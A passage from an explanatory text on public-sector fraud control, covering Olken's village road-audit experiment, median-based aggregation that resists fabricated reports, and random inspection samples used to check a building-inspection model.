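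Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit, but Olken told a random group of villages in advance that they were certain to be audited. He measured missing money by comparing what each village said it had spent with an estimate of what the road had cost. For that estimate, engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate the materials used, and surveys established local prices and wages.

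Promising an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from about 28 percent. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average. So audits worked better than local participation, but about two thirds of the losses remained even when an audit was certain.

A simple calculation shows why certainty may not be enough. An official who can steal $1,000 risks a loss of

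chance of audit × chance that the audit leads to punishment × penalty.

If an audit has a 5 percent chance of leading to a $10,000 penalty, an official who is certain to be audited still faces an expected loss of only $500. Olken found that auditors mostly identified breaches of procedure and seldom had proof that would support a prosecution. Officials also adapted by giving more project jobs to their relatives. An agency that checks for only one kind of abuse should expect some abuse to shift to forms it doesn't check.

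### Averages that resist false reports

Auditing every sensor reading or survey answer is too slow and expensive. A cheaper precaution is to combine the reports in a way that limits the effect of false ones.

An ordinary mean does not limit how far one false report can shift the result. If 999 honest reports average zero and one person falsely reports a million, the mean becomes 1,000. A larger lie would move it further, however small the liar's share of the reports.

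The median, or middle report, can limit the effect of extreme false reports. Suppose honest reports follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fabricators supply 10 percent of all reports, all of them enormous. The half of all reports that lie below the median are then all honest, and they make up 50/90, or 55.6 percent, of the honest reports. On this bell curve, 55.6 percent of values lie below 0.14, so the false reports move the median from 0 to 0.14. Making them even larger would not move it further.

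| Share of reports fabricated | Most that the median can move | Most that the mean can move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | No limit |
| 20% | 0.32 | No limit |
| 30% | 0.57 | No limit |
| 40% | 0.97 | No limit |
| 50% | No limit | No limit |

The figures assume a large sample. They show that protection weakens quickly as the share of fabricated reports approaches half, and that above half the fabricators decide the result.

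A public agency can use a median safely only if it can prevent one person from sending many reports. In the net neutrality case, most of the comments were fabricated, so a median of opinions would have measured what the fabricators submitted. Checking people's identities would help, but it reduces privacy and shuts out people without the right documents. It may also discourage tenants who would report a landlord only anonymously.

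A median also needs about 57 percent more reports than a mean to reach the same precision when all reports are honest and follow a bell curve. Duffie and Dworczak cite work suggesting that a median could greatly reduce the incentive to manipulate a financial benchmark, but the net effect on accuracy in a setting like theirs was unknown.

The most serious drawback of using a median is that it can hide real but unusual problems that affect a minority. Suppose six of a city's ten air sensors read 20 and the four near a factory read 90. The median is 20, just as it would be if the air near the factory were clean. The mean is 48, which doesn't describe any neighbourhood but at least shows that something is wrong. A city that uses a median should also publish the readings by district and investigate groups of high values instead of discarding them.

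### Cases that the rule did not choose

Neither a median nor an honest auditor helps with cases that never enter the data, such as buildings that an inspection model does not select. Inspectors can address this by reserving some visits for a random sample of those buildings.

Suppose a city inspects 1,000 buildings a month, chosen by a model, and inspectors find danger in 30 percent of them. Unknown to the city, 5 percent of the buildings the model passes over are also dangerous. If the city uses 50 of its monthly visits to inspect a random sample of the buildings passed over, it has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous building in the first month. After a year, the 600 random visits can estimate the 5 percent rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. The number of visits needed is almost the same whether the city has 20,000 buildings or 2 million.

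Choosing 50 visits at random means the city finds fewer dangerous buildings now. The model would have found 15 in those visits, whereas random choice finds two or three, so the city misses 12 or 13 of the roughly 300 it would otherwise have found each month. In return, it learns whether its model is still better than chance, as DWP did with its advances model. Itkin cites work by Henderson and others on the same trade-off in American tax audits, between catching evaders now and keeping an unbiased estimate of evasion in the whole population.

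Random visits often miss very rare problems. If one building in 1,000 had a fault, 600 random visits in a year would have a 45 percent chance of finding at least one example. The city could draw more of its sample from the groups it is most worried about, as long as it records each building's chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards.

The random sample also has to be protected from the problems that affected the ordinary data. Landlords who learn the list in advance can prepare, and inspectors who see the model's score first may look less carefully at a building rated safe. The simplest safeguards are to keep the list secret until the day of the visit and to withhold the score until the inspector has written the report.

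Random selection also imposes on people who have done nothing to attract attention. A tenant has to let a stranger into her home, and a benefit claimant may have to hand over bank statements. If the agency withholds payments during a random check, it can leave an innocent person without money for food. The agency can avoid most of that harm by continuing to pay, at the risk of overpaying some people for a few more weeks.

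Random inspection alone can't restore the evidence the city lost by repairing its old boilers. While the repairs continued, random visits would show only that buildings with old boilers were safe, although they would reveal when boilers began to fail again. To measure directly what the repairs achieve, the city would have to leave some dangerous boilers unrepaired for comparison, which it could not justify. The city can instead record each boiler's condition before the repair and train the model on that.
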